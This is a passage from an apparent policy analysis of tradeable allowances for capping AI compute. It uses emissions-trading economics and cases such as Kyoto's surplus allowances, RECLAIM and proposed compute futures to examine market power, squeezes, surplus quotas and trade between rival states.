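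Copying Alaska's owner-on-board rule for compute would be difficult. Even if a regulator forbade holders to lease out allowances and required them to run the chips themselves, a holder could buy chips, run them and rent them to the developer that would have leased the allowances, as cloud companies do. Reserving allowances for universities or public laboratories looks more practical, if the government gives them the allowances and forbids them to sell.

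The regulator would also need the power to take back allowances. American fishing quotas are legally permits, which the government can reduce or revoke without compensation, but many holders consider them property. A compute cap might have to shrink by two-thirds or more every year to keep up with better software, and a company that had paid billions for a permanent share would fight each cut. Congress became uneasy enough about fishing quotas to block new programmes for six years, until 2002, and Newell and colleagues (2005) describe a Senate bill that would have banned selling or leasing them. Allowances that expire after a few years and go back to auction would reduce these disputes and give newcomers a regular chance to bid. The largest developers could still win every auction, though, and a term much shorter than the life of a data centre would discourage smaller firms from building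 one.

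## Could one buyer or a few control the price of compute allowances?

A developer that trades a large share of all the allowances can profit by moving their price. It can buy fewer than it otherwise would to keep the price down or, when selling, hold some back to keep the price up. Either way, some of the computing stays with firms that value it less.

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, worked out how far a single dominant firm would move the price. Suppose the cap is 10 allowances, and one dominant developer shares the market with a group of small ones. The next unit of compute is worth $10 to the dominant developer, minus $1 for every unit it already uses. The same is true of the small developers taken together. The best split is 5 units each, where another unit is worth $5 to either side. No small developer can influence the price alone, so they trade until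 another unit is worth the price to them.

If the dominant developer starts with no allowances and buys *x*, the small developers keep 10 − *x*, and the last one they keep is worth *x* dollars to them. The price is therefore $*x* and the total bill is *x*². Buying four allowances instead of three raises the bill from $9 to $16, so the fourth costs $7 but adds only $6.50 of value. The developer gains the most when the value of another allowance, 10 − *x*, equals what it adds to the bill, 2*x*. It buys 3.33 allowances at $3.33 each and gains $16.67, compared with $12.50 if it bought five at $5.

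If the dominant developer starts with all 10 allowances instead, it sells 3.33 at $6.67 each. In general, if it starts with *a* allowances, it uses (10 + *a*)/3 units, and the price in dollars is the same number.

| Dominant developer starts with | What it trades | Price | Value lost compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys 3.33 | $3.33 | $2.78 |
| 2 | Buys 2 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 5 | Nothing | $5.00 | None |
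| 8 | Sells 2 | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 | Sells 3.33 | $6.67 | $2.78 |

Montgomery's result, that the starting split of allowances affects only how wealth is distributed, fails here because the split also affects where the computing happens. The loss is modest in this example. Trade still delivers eight-ninths of the possible gain however the allowances are first divided, and total compute stays at 10. Most of the harm falls on the small developers, who lose $6.94 when the dominant developer holds the price at $3.33, while the dominant developer gains $4.17.

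A large share of the allowances doesn't by itself give a firm control over their price. A developer that receives 60 percent of the allowances, and would use 60 percent at a competitive price, gains nothing by moving the price. An authority that knew enough could give every large firm exactly what it would end up using, but Hahn (1981) saw a drawback to this in his doctoral thesis. Existing firms would have no reason to trade, so a reliable price would form slowly and a newcomer would struggle to find a seller.

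### Several large traders

Large sellers who act separately have less control over the price, because each one that holds back allowances also raises the price its rivals receive. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) surveys models of this kind. If the cap rises to 15 and large developers receive all the allowances, they would use 10 and sell 5 to small developers at a competitive price of $5. If one firm has all the allowances and all of the large developers' business, it sells only 3, at $7. If two firms each have half of both, the price is $6.25. With five equal firms it is $5.59, and with ten it is $5.31. But if the two firms agree on how much to sell, the price goes back to $7.

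This arithmetic doesn't hold when hardly any small traders are left. In one of Montero's examples, one large firm has all the permits it could use, another has none, and everyone else is tiny. Under the standard model, the two firms trade almost nothing because each worries about moving the price, and the total cost is twice that of an efficient deal. Montero finds this unreasonable, since the two firms could negotiate directly. The United States and China would be in roughly that position, so their price would depend on bargaining, and probably on whatever else the two governments wanted from each other.

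Dividing a national quota among many competing firms wouldn't necessarily stop a government from influencing the price. Montero points out that a government can still act as one large seller by taxing permit exports, or as one large buyer by subsidising technology that reduces its firms' need for permits. A government that could veto each foreign sale of compute allowances could restrict supply in the same way and justify it on national security grounds.

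Banking, or saving permits for later, helps a large seller much more than a large buyer. In a model by Montero and Matti Liski, firms can save a surplus of permits for when the cap is tighter. If one large firm owns the whole surplus and sells it gradually, the opening price is 55 percent above the competitive level and total costs are 28 percent higher. If small firms own it and the large firm has to buy, the opening price falls by less than 5 percent, because the small firms know the buyer will come back for more and they wait to sell. An authority that shrank saved compute allowances each year to keep up with better software would remove most of the seller's advantage.

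### Buying allowances to keep them from rivals

The dominant firm in Hahn's model cares only about the permit price. According to Montero, Misiolek and Elder added a second motive in 1989. A firm may buy extra permits, or refuse to sell them, to raise the costs of permit holders that compete with it for customers.

In the first example, suppose the dominant developer can charge its own customers $2 more in total for each unit its rivals go without. If it starts with 5 allowances, it now buys another 0.67 instead of none and pushes the price to $5.67, although the last unit is worth only $4.33 to it as computing. If it starts with none, it buys 4 instead of 3.33, which is closer to the best split, because the wish to hurt rivals partly cancels the wish to keep the price low. Misiolek and Elder likewise found that the wish to hurt rivals can make the market work better or worse, depending on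 who receives the permits.

Montero doubts that anyone could detect this from trading records. In his example, the dominant firm also produces less in order to raise the price of its product. That leaves it with spare permits, and it trades exactly as much as it would have without the second motive. The offset would probably be weaker in AI, where a developer trying to stay ahead has little reason to cut its own output.

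### Evidence from southern California and the sulphur market

The best-known case of suspected abuse comes from RECLAIM, southern California's market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Power stations that sold into the state's electricity market had received nearly a quarter of the permits. During the California power crisis of 2000 and 2001, permit prices rose well above average. Kolstad and Wolak, whose study Montero summarises, found that generators used the high prices mainly to justify higher bids for their electricity, perhaps because they expected a regulator to ask them later to show that their bids reflected their costs.

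Overpaying for permits can be profitable because one high bid can set the price for all the electricity a generator sells. For example, a generator might sell 1,000 megawatt-hours, emit a pound of nitrogen oxides for each, and already have most of the permits it needs. If it buys the last 100 permits at $10 above the usual price, it spends an extra $1,000. It can then raise its bid by $10 per megawatt-hour to match, and if that bid sets the market price, it receives an extra $10,000.

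Montero isn't fully convinced, because a regulator could ask why a generator kept buying at the top of the price range. Holland and Moore found that some plants held more permits than would be expected in a competitive market, but didn't explain why. The evidence from RECLAIM therefore suggests but doesn't prove that a permit market can make an existing problem worse. A cloud company with a cost-based government contract could use expensive compute allowances in much the same way.

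The American sulphur dioxide market is evidence that a few large holders may not control the price of allowances. Four companies received 43 percent of the allowances for 1995 to 1999, yet two studies found no sign that they moved the price. The companies bought heavily from 2000 on, which doesn't fit the idea that they were raising prices to profit as sellers. They also sold large quantities, which a buyer trying to keep prices low wouldn't do. One of them, Southern Company, had sold about 1.5 million allowances by the end of 2000. Montero, who co-wrote both studies, says neither is a formal test, because neither compares prices with the companies' costs of cutting emissions.

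### How few firms hold the compute?

For AI, even the basic numbers are hard to find. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, warns that "dominant market participants may wield significant pricing power", but it doesn't give any company's market share. It asks the public how to measure the concentration of suppliers and how much of the supply comes from the largest ones.

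The United States has almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, so quotas based on existing clusters would give it about the same share of allowances. It would be a dominant seller only if its firms would use far fewer than that at a competitive price. Quotas based on population would give it about 4%, and its government could then hold the price down by limiting how many allowances American firms bought abroad. The way quotas are divided would therefore affect who could control the price.

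In a market between laboratories, the number of independent sellers matters most. Five separate sellers would raise the price by about 12 percent in the earlier example, which is probably tolerable. But several laboratories may depend on one cloud company for their chips, and if that company held the allowances, five buyers of compute could face a single seller.

### Futures on rented chips

Companies already rent AI chips by the hour, and exchanges want to offer contracts on the rental price. These contracts aren't allowances, because no government caps the computing behind them. They still matter for a quota scheme, because anyone renting out a chip that needed an allowance would include the allowance's cost in the rent. A regulator would also use rents to judge whether allowance prices made sense.

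The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced in August that it would launch two futures contracts on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. One covers a month's rent for an Nvidia H100 chip, and the other a month's rent for the newer B200. Payouts would depend on indexes of hourly rents published by the price tracker Silicon Data. Suppose a developer expects to rent H100s in March and buys March contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index averages $3 that month, each contract pays the developer 50 cents an hour for about 730 hours, or $365, which covers the extra rent. If the index averages less than $2.50, the developer loses money on the contracts but saves on rent.

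An American exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC's preliminary view is that companies set most compute prices in private deals, and that prices vary widely between providers, regions and contract types. It adds that compute may lack the standardisation and trading volume that a futures market usually needs. When CME Group (2026) first announced the partnership in May, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, likewise called the compute markets "highly fragmented" and offered the company's indexes as the remedy.

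The CFTC is particularly concerned about indexes that use the rates providers advertise. A provider with 10,000 contracts would gain $730,000 if it raised a month's index by 10 cents an hour. It might do so by raising its advertised rate, and it would lose little business because its biggest customers would keep paying privately agreed prices. It could also move chips on or off a rental platform whose prices feed the index, or refuse to make deals during the hours when the index maker collects prices. The CFTC asks whether an exchange should be allowed to list a contract if the regulator can't check the data behind it.

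An index based only on completed deals is harder to fake, but one large provider can still influence the average if only a few deals take place each day. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a rival exchange operator, plans futures on such an index from the data company Ornn, according to Markets Media's *Compute becomes currency of the AI age*. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, so the exchange using Silicon Data's index would presumably also want to keep DRW's traders from seeing index data before publication.

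The CFTC has been slow to approve compute futures, even though its chairman, Michael Selig, has said the United States can't win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute (Mondaq, 2026). CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, questioned the length of the review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). On 21 September the regulator extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a Chinese news report. By late October it had received more than 100 comments, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

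In November the Financial Times reported that the CFTC would delay approval of compute futures by at least another 60 days, which would put the first trades in early 2027 at the earliest. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. One said the regulator wanted the market to succeed from the start and wouldn't let Wall Street rush it. The CFTC declined to comment, and no later decision is known.

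An allowance market would avoid some of these problems. All allowances would be identical, and the registry would record each transfer, so the authority could require traders to report prices too. But the market would be more exposed to a squeeze, in which one trader buys up something that others must deliver. When chip rents rise, suppliers can bring more chips to market, but no one can create more allowances under a fixed cap. Suppose that just before the surrender date some firms are 50 allowances short, and one trader owns the only 60 to spare. The firms have already done the computing, so they can't reduce their need. If the fine is $260 for each missing allowance, the trader can charge almost that much for allowances that sold for $52 a month earlier.

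### Safeguards and what they cost

Regulators can limit market power in several ways, but most of them also make it harder for honest firms to trade. A market is liquid when a firm can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, which requires many traders willing to trade with it.

Position limits restrict how many futures contracts one trader may hold. They would reduce the profit from pushing an index up or down, but they would also restrict the trading firms that take the other side of developers' contracts. If ten developers each want to buy 1,000 contracts and only three trading firms are willing to sell, a limit of 2,000 per firm means the developers can buy only 6,000 of the 10,000 they want. Position limits also wouldn't reduce a cloud company's power over the rents themselves. The CFTC asks how to estimate the supply of compute, which would be the basis for the limits, but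 any estimate made without company data would be a guess.

Holding limits cap how many allowances one participant can own, much as ownership ceilings limit quota holdings in some fisheries. In Hahn's example, a limit of 6 would force a dominant developer that started with 10 to sell 4, which would lower the price from $6.67 to $6. The limit would not affect a dominant buyer, who keeps the price low by holding only 3.33. It would also block useful trades if the largest developer had the best use for more compute. If each unit were worth $4 more to that developer than in the example, the best split would give it 7. A limit of 6 would leave its last unit worth $8 to it and $6 to the small developers. A regulator might accept the loss of such trades if the purpose of the cap is to prevent very large training runs.

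Disclosing trades would make a squeeze visible before the surrender date and give newcomers a reference price for bargaining. But if a firm has to publish each purchase as it happens, sellers will raise their prices before it has finished buying, so it may buy less or avoid the market. Public prices also make it easier for a small group of sellers to keep to an unspoken agreement, because each can see when another undercuts it. The authority could receive trade reports immediately and publish only weekly totals. Between rival states, even those totals might reveal when one side was preparing a large training run.

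A use-it-or-lose-it rule lets the authority take back allowances that a holder leaves idle. It would work against the trader with 60 spare allowances if the authority acted before the surrender date, but not against the developer that bought extra allowances to hurt its rivals, because that developer used them all. Holders could also keep their allowances by running pointless calculations, which would cost them little more than electricity. Firms would keep fewer spare allowances, so one that ran short during the year would find fewer sellers. The rule also works against a cap meant to improve safety, because it pushes firms to use allowances they would otherwise leave idle, which increases computing.

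Regular auctions give newcomers a chance to bid and can also defeat a squeeze. The squeeze in the earlier example would fail if the authority auctioned a reserve of 50 allowances, taken from within the cap, just before the surrender date. However, trading between auctions may largely stop, because a firm that can bid next month has less reason to look for a seller today.

But an ordinary auction doesn't remove the advantage of being large. Suppose the authority auctions all 10 allowances in Hahn's example at a single price. If everyone bids what the allowances are worth to them, the dominant developer gets 5 at $5 each. Montero shows that the dominant developer can do better by not bidding. The small developers then win all 10, and the dominant developer buys 3.33 from them at $3.33 each, as if it had started with none. The authority would collect at most about $33 instead of $50.

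Montero's remedy is to refund part of each bidder's payment, so that a bidder pays only what the others lose by not getting its allowances. In the example, the small developers' computing is worth $50 with 10 allowances and $37.50 with 5, so the dominant developer would pay $12.50 for its 5. It would come out $25 ahead, compared with $16.67 if it skips the auction. Because the refund depends only on the other bids, a bidder has no reason to misstate its own. The design still produces an efficient result if a group of firms bids together.

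The difficulty is that large buyers would get much bigger refunds than small ones. When Montero simulated the auction for polluters on a Chilean river, the refunds ranged from $38 for the smallest to $577,913 for a paper mill. In the compute example, the dominant developer would pay an average of $2.50 per allowance and the small developers close to $5. A government would have to explain to start-ups why the largest company in the industry was paying about half as much per allowance as they were.

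## What happens when states can sell allowances they never needed?

Suppose states A and B each receive 100 allowances. A would use only 60 units of compute, and B wants 150. If they can't trade, A uses 60 and B stops at its limit of 100, for a total of 160. If they can trade, A sells its 40 spare allowances to B, which then uses 140, for a total of 200. Trading raises actual use by 40 without breaking the cap of 200.

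This happens only because A never needed the allowances it sold. If A had been using 100 units and cut back to 60 in order to sell, the two states together would use 200 units with or without trade. Critics call A's spare 40 units "hot air", a surplus that exists because negotiators set a state's quota above what it would have used anyway.

### The Kyoto surplus

The best-known case comes from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Each country received allowances equal to its base-year emissions multiplied by its percentage target and by five, the number of years in the period, as UNFCCC's *Modalities for the accounting of assigned amounts* sets out. Each allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and governments could sell them to each other.

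The Kyoto Protocol's base year for most countries was 1990, just before the Soviet Union dissolved and much of its heavy industry collapsed. Russia and Ukraine agreed not to exceed their 1990 emissions when they were already emitting far less. In 2007 Russia was still 34 percent below its 1990 level, according to the Finnish research institute FIIA (2017). *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss 2013) puts the total surplus at over 13 billion allowances, including 5.8 billion for Russia, 2.6 billion for Ukraine and 0.8 billion for Poland. Britain and Germany had about half a billion each, partly because of the recession that began in 2008.

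Negotiators knew in 1997 that there would be a surplus but couldn't know its size. An early study, *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, forecast a Russian surplus of between 33 million and 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending mostly on how fast the economy recovered. The later estimate is well above the top of that range, though the early study covered only carbon dioxide from energy.

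*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that the participating countries beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and estimated hot air, the allowances states never needed, at 2.2 billion. The joint target was a 4 percent cut from the base year. According to *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014), the target would have been a 22.5 percent cut without the hot air, and the countries would have narrowly missed it.

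Most of the surplus found no buyer. Negotiators had expected the United States to buy a great deal of it, but the United States never ratified the treaty. Eastern European countries exported about 800 million allowances on balance, and Morel and Shishlov think most of those moved automatically when companies traded within the EU carbon market. Japan, the main government buyer, bought 226 million. The price fell from €13 in 2008 to less than €0.50 in 2012, according to the campaign group Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*

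### Slovakia's sale

Governments usually sold these allowances privately and kept the prices confidential, as Aldrich and Koerner point out in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (2012). Poland reportedly received €10 per allowance in December 2008. Japan paid Ukraine $375 million for 30 million allowances in 2009, or $12.50 each, and Estonia sold 72.6 million for a little over €5 each.

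In 2008 Slovakia sold 15 million allowances for €5.05 each to Interblue, a small, new American company. The government held no tender or auction, and journalists found that an Interblue manager had previously worked at the environment ministry, according to Transparency International's *Emission Trading Scandal in Slovakia*. Japan then paid Interblue €8.20 each, which would give the company a margin of about €47 million. The Kyoto Protocol let countries keep unsold allowances, but the Slovak Spectator (2014) reports an investigator's finding that the minister told the cabinet Slovakia would lose any it didn't sell by the end of the year.

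The opposition and the media put Slovakia's loss at €40 million or more, and the highest estimate is €75 million. Interblue later sued the ministry for €34.6 million and lost in the Supreme Court, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Slovakia wins legal battle against Interblue Group*. Ukraine cancelled two deals totalling 150 million allowances because it feared the same kind of resale.

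### Selling hot air to pay for emission cuts

Buyers didn't want to look as if they were paying for nothing, so many deals went through Green Investment Schemes, in which the seller promised to spend the money on cutting emissions. Aldrich and Koerner distinguish "hard" schemes, which aim for measurable cuts, sometimes a tonne cut for every allowance sold, from "soft" ones, which fund helpful activities such as loan guarantees. The Protocol required neither kind. Japan said it would buy only allowances backed by such a scheme, but outsiders couldn't check whether it did, because the public transaction log recorded only transfers between countries. Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania sold allowances before their schemes were fully set up.

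Even an honest scheme may not lower total emissions. Suppose A sells its 40 spare allowances and spends the money on cutting its own use from 60 to 50, which frees ten more allowances. If A sells those too, B uses ten more units and the total returns to 200. To keep the total at 190, A would have to cancel those ten allowances.

Ukraine's scheme led to years of accusations. In 2010 a new government hired American law firms to carry out an audit. They alleged that the previous government, under Yulia Tymoshenko, had misapplied $290 million from the sales, according to The Moscow Times (2010). The auditors said she had spent the money on pensions, and she denied wrongdoing. Another American law firm and an accounting company reviewed the audit, and one of the lawyers said it was not "worth the paper it is written on", the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports. Japan said its own checks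 had found no misuse.

The next government did no better. Kyiv Post's *Tax ministry* reports an allegation that 2.9 billion of the 4.7 billion hryvnia from the sales went to fraudulent companies. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine returns €5 mln in unspent AAU funds to Japan* reports that Japan asked for the unspent money after the promised projects were delayed three times, and Ukraine returned €5 million.

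### Turning surplus into project credits

European companies couldn't use another country's surplus allowances in the EU carbon market, but they could use credits from projects that cut emissions abroad. Under Joint Implementation, a Kyoto mechanism for projects in countries with targets, the host country issued a credit for each tonne a project saved and cancelled one of its own allowances. In theory this protected the cap, because if a project's savings weren't real, the host would still have lost the allowances and would have to cut emissions somewhere else.

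That safeguard fails if the host has allowances to spare. Suppose A approves a project that claims to save ten units but would have gone ahead anyway. A cancels ten allowances and still has 90, 30 more than it needs. The buyer uses ten more units, and nobody uses fewer. Over 90 percent of the credits came from Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine judged projects at nitric acid plants against the most lenient baseline, while France, which had few allowances to spare, was much stricter with the same kind of project.

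Countries had issued almost 872 million Joint Implementation credits by March 2015, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute's brief *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* In the underlying study of the same name, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three-quarters of the credits probably didn't represent cuts caused by the scheme. That proportion is an estimate, because they examined a random sample of 60 projects and had to judge what each company would have done without the money. They calculated that the credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Companies used almost two-thirds of the credits in the EU market, which may have weakened the EU's target by some 400 million tonnes, according to European Sources Online's *Kyoto protocol’s carbon credit scheme ‘increased emissions by 600m tonnes’*.

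### Rules meant to contain the problem

Kyoto's negotiators had worried that a government would sell allowances it was going to need and then exceed its limit. To prevent this, the commitment period reserve required each country to keep at least 90 percent of its original allowances, or enough to cover five years of emissions at its latest reported level, whichever was lower. In the opening example, A uses 60 units, so it must keep 60 allowances and may sell 40. A state that uses 98 units must keep 90 and may sell 10. The rule limits overselling to a small amount, but it does nothing about hot air, because it lets a state sell every allowance it doesn't need.

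Kyoto also let countries carry all their unused allowances into the next period, 2013 to 2020. Kollmuss notes that 13 billion allowances would have been enough for countries with new targets to avoid any further cuts until well after 2020. In Doha in 2012, governments kept the right to carry allowances over but restricted their use. A country could use its own old surplus only for emissions above its new quota. It could buy other countries' surplus only up to 2 percent of its original first-period allowances. Russia, which had declined a second target, couldn't sell to countries that had accepted one. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and several others also declared they wouldn't buy any surplus.

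To prevent a new surplus, governments agreed to cancel any allowances above a country's average emissions from 2008 to 2010. Kollmuss gives the example of a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and promised a 20 percent cut. It would receive 1,200 allowances a year, or 9,600 over eight years. If it emitted 1,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2010, it would keep 8,000 and lose 1,600. Applied to every country with a target, the rule would cancel about 3.6 billion allowances and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion.

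Ukraine had promised to keep its emissions 24 percent below their 1990 level, and the new rule turned that into 58 percent. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw. The rule may also have left a loophole, because a country that couldn't use its old allowances might swap them for new ones from a country with a tighter target.

### Why sellers ask for more

A surplus can also arise because governments expect to sell it. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) compares the quotas countries choose for themselves with and without trade. Countries that worry more about pollution usually choose fewer allowances if they can trade, while less worried countries may choose more, so trade can increase the total.

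In a small example with compute, the first unit is worth $100 to each of two states, one worried about harm and one relaxed. Each further unit is worth 50 cents less than the one before to the worried state and $1 less to the relaxed one. Every unit that anyone uses does $40 of harm to the worried state and $10 to the relaxed one. Without trade, each state raises its quota until the value it gets from another unit equals the harm that unit does to it.

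| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Worried state's quota | 120 | 105 |
| Worried state's use | 120 | 150 |
| Relaxed state's quota | 90 | 120 |
| Relaxed state's use | 90 | 75 |
| Total | 210 | 225 |

With trade, the price settles at $25, the average of the two harms. The relaxed state now claims allowances it won't use, because each one sells for $25 and does it only $10 of harm. It stops at 120 because each extra allowance lowers the price by a third of a dollar, which costs it $15 on the 45 it sells. The worried state chooses a smaller quota than before because it can buy the rest, but its reduction is smaller than the relaxed state's increase.

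Trade can also lower the total. If each extra unit of computing is worth 50 cents less than the one before in the relaxed state, and $1 less in the worried state, trade cuts the total from 240 units to 225. In both cases, the states would do best together at 150 units, where the last unit is worth $50, equal to the harm it does to both states combined. *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (2010) is similarly pessimistic, concluding that when states choose their quotas strategically, trading them will mainly redistribute income.

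Helm assumes that each state sets its own limit, which fits the Paris Agreement of 2015 better than the Kyoto Protocol, where governments bargained over each other's targets. Bargaining can restrain a state that asks for too much. But a state whose participation the others need can still hold out for a large quota, and it has more reason to if it can sell what it doesn't use.

### Surplus as the price of joining

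The Kyoto treaty could take effect only if its members had accounted for at least 55 percent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew, the treaty could not reach that threshold without Russia. Aldrich and Koerner say that Russia decided to ratify because of the 1990 baseline, which everyone knew would give it a surplus. Morel and Shishlov suggest another reason, that the EU may have backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization in return. The surplus probably helped persuade Russia to join, but nobody can say whether Russia would have joined without it.

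Russians had reason to think they were entitled to their surplus allowances, because the fall in emissions had come with years of hardship and they expected the economy to grow again. Before the Copenhagen climate talks of 2009, the Dutch environment agency PBL warned that cancelling the surplus against Russia's will might drive the country out of a future treaty.

A generous quota can still be worth granting if the state's compute use would otherwise grow without any limit. Suppose A uses 60 units now but would use 180 in ten years if it stayed outside the agreement. If the other states give it 100 allowances, which it can sell, total use rises by up to 40 at first. Ten years later, total use is 80 lower than if A had stayed out. The bargain fails if A's use never grows, as roughly happened with Russia, whose emissions recovered much less than its government expected.

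Selling allowances also gives poorer states an income that doesn't depend on a richer country's aid budget. Cash would be better economically because it doesn't let anyone use more compute, but parliaments are usually more willing to let companies buy allowances than to pay another government for signing a treaty.

### Who would have spare compute allowances?

If governments allocated a compute cap in proportion to population, most countries would have a surplus on the first day. Suppose they set the cap at the 15 million H100-equivalents that exist now. The United States would receive about 4 percent of the allowances, or 600,000. It has about three-quarters of the advanced AI clusters, and if it has the same share of all chips, it has about 11.25 million H100-equivalents. All other countries together would receive 14.4 million allowances and have about 3.75 million H100-equivalents.

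Without trade, this cap would force American companies to switch off nearly all their AI chips, and the world total would fall 70 percent, from 15 million to about 4.4 million. With trade, they could buy enough allowances to keep all their chips running, and the total would not fall.

The United States would reject such a quota without trade, but might accept it if other states were willing to sell allowances. If an allowance leased for $1,000 a year, American companies would pay about $10.7 billion a year for the 10.65 million they lacked. Most of that money would go to populous countries with few data centres, such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria, giving them a good reason to join.

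Quotas based on existing chips would leave little surplus at the start. A surplus could appear later if AI investment collapsed in one country, as industry did in the Soviet Union.

### How long the surplus would last

Russia's surplus lasted for decades, but a compute surplus could disappear much faster. If a state used 60 of its 100 allowances and its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, it would need all 100 in about six months. A state using only one would need just under five years. If the authority also cut every quota to a third of its previous size each year to keep up with better software, the second state would use up its surplus in a little over two years. Many poorer countries couldn't build that fast, because they lack electricity and money. At 30 percent growth a year and with no quota cuts, the state using one allowance would need more than 17 years.

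A state that expects to grow should lease its spare allowances rather than sell them. Otherwise it might have to buy them back at a much higher price a few years later, when its own companies need them.

A ban on selling allowances might not stop the surplus from being used. Foreign companies could build data centres in A, use its 40 spare allowances there and send the results home over the internet. Total use would be 200 again, even though A had sold no allowances. A rule against hot air would therefore have to cover foreign-owned data centres as well as sales.

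### Limits based on use, and allowances that expire

Governments could copy the Doha rule and cap each state's quota at its recent use. In the opening example, A would get 60 allowances and the surplus would disappear. But this would also stop A from increasing its use, and poorer states would have as much reason to walk away as Ukraine did. A milder version would let A keep all 100 allowances for its own use but sell only those it freed by cutting below 60. Total use would start at 160 and rise towards 200 only as A built its own data centres. A could cheat by running pointless calculations in the years that set the baseline.

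Expiry dates prevent states from stockpiling unused allowances. If allowances never expire, A can save 40 a year and have 200 after five years, enough to cover B's whole shortfall for four years. If they expire each year, negotiators don't inherit a stockpile as they did at Doha. But A can still sell 40 each year, and it has a strong reason to sell them cheaply before they become worthless.

The simplest remedy is to set quotas on the assumption that states will sell whatever they don't need. If A receives 100 allowances and B only 60, A sells its spare 40 to B, B uses 100, and the total is 160. B does as much computing as it would have done under the original quotas without trade, but it pays A for 40 of the units. That payment gives A a reason to join, and the cap limits actual use. However, B gets a smaller quota than A even though it wants more than twice as much compute. In B's position,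 the United States would probably find that hard to accept.

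## Would a state sell part of its limit to a rival?

A firm selling an allowance mostly cares about the price. A government would also care who bought it, because a rival could use the compute to design weapons or to overtake the seller's own companies. A sale can harm a third state too, and neither the buyer nor the seller has to count that state's losses.

Suppose state C has a spare allowance. It is worth $2 to state A, but state B loses $5 if A gets it. In an ordinary market A would buy the allowance, and the three states together would end up $3 worse off. B would gain by paying C between $2 and $5 not to sell.

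### Paying an owner not to sell

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how much an owner in C's position could earn. Its main example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them or their nuclear material. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons. The paper assumes that Russia also cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. In a similar case, China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

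In their model, the owner earns the most by threatening to sell to the buyer each state fears most unless that state pays. Suppose C's allowance is also worth $2 to B, and A would lose $4 if B got it. C tells B that it will sell to A unless B pays almost $5, and tells A that it will sell to B unless A pays almost $4. Both pay, so C keeps the allowance and collects nearly $9, although the computing is worth no more than $2 to either state.

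In general, the most the owner can collect is

*R* = Σ*w*ᵢ + max(0, *v*₁ − *h*₁, *v*₂ − *h*₂, …)

where *w*ᵢ is the most that state *i* could lose from someone else getting the allowance, *v*ᵢ is what the allowance is worth to state *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the total harm to the others if state *i* gets it. In the example, the first term is 5 + 4 = 9. The second is zero, because a sale to A would destroy $3 and a sale to B would destroy $2. The owner sells only if some buyer values the allowance more than its purchase would hurt everyone else.

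The two buyers, A and B, would both have been better off if negotiators had never issued C's allowance, which is another argument against surplus quotas. A and B could agree not to buy it, but C would then offer it for slightly less than it was worth to them, and either would be tempted to accept. In the model, the buyers can't pay each other, so B can't pay A to refuse.

The model also assumes that the owner keeps its word. Ukraine couldn't sell weapons it had already destroyed, but a state with a compute quota would receive new allowances every year and could make the same threat again. B would therefore be wiser to pay C to cancel its spare allowances permanently. C may also be unable to tell how much harm each buyer would do. If it has to rely on an average, it may make a sale that destroys value or refuse one that would create it.

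### When the seller needs the compute too

Jehiel and colleagues assume that the object harms nobody while the owner keeps it. That assumption fits a spare allowance, but not one the seller would have used. If the United States sold China an allowance that American firms were using, China would gain a unit of compute and face a rival with one unit fewer.

Suppose a unit is worth $44 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, and each state loses $20 from every unit the other uses. The seller needs at least $64 to cover the lost computing and the harm from a stronger rival. The buyer will pay up to $80, because it gets $60 of computing and avoids the $20 loss from the seller using the unit. They can still agree on a price such as $70, and their combined gain is $16, the same as if they were not rivals.

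Rivalry therefore prevents a sale only if the seller fears falling behind more than the buyer values moving ahead. If falling behind would do the seller $50 of harm instead of $20, the seller needs $94, but the buyer still offers only $80. Two roughly equal states would probably be in this position, since either would lose more by becoming clearly weaker than it would gain by becoming clearly stronger. The United States already limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy, even though American firms would profit from selling them.

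### Three treaties with transferable limits

At least three treaties, covering weapons, chemicals and fishing, allow states to transfer shares of a limit to each other. The rules differ mostly in who may receive a share.

| | Weapons in Europe | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Pacific fishing days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could receive a share | States in the same alliance group | Any party to the treaty | The other members |
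| Deadline for notice | 90 days ahead | The time of the transfer | 31 January of the following year |
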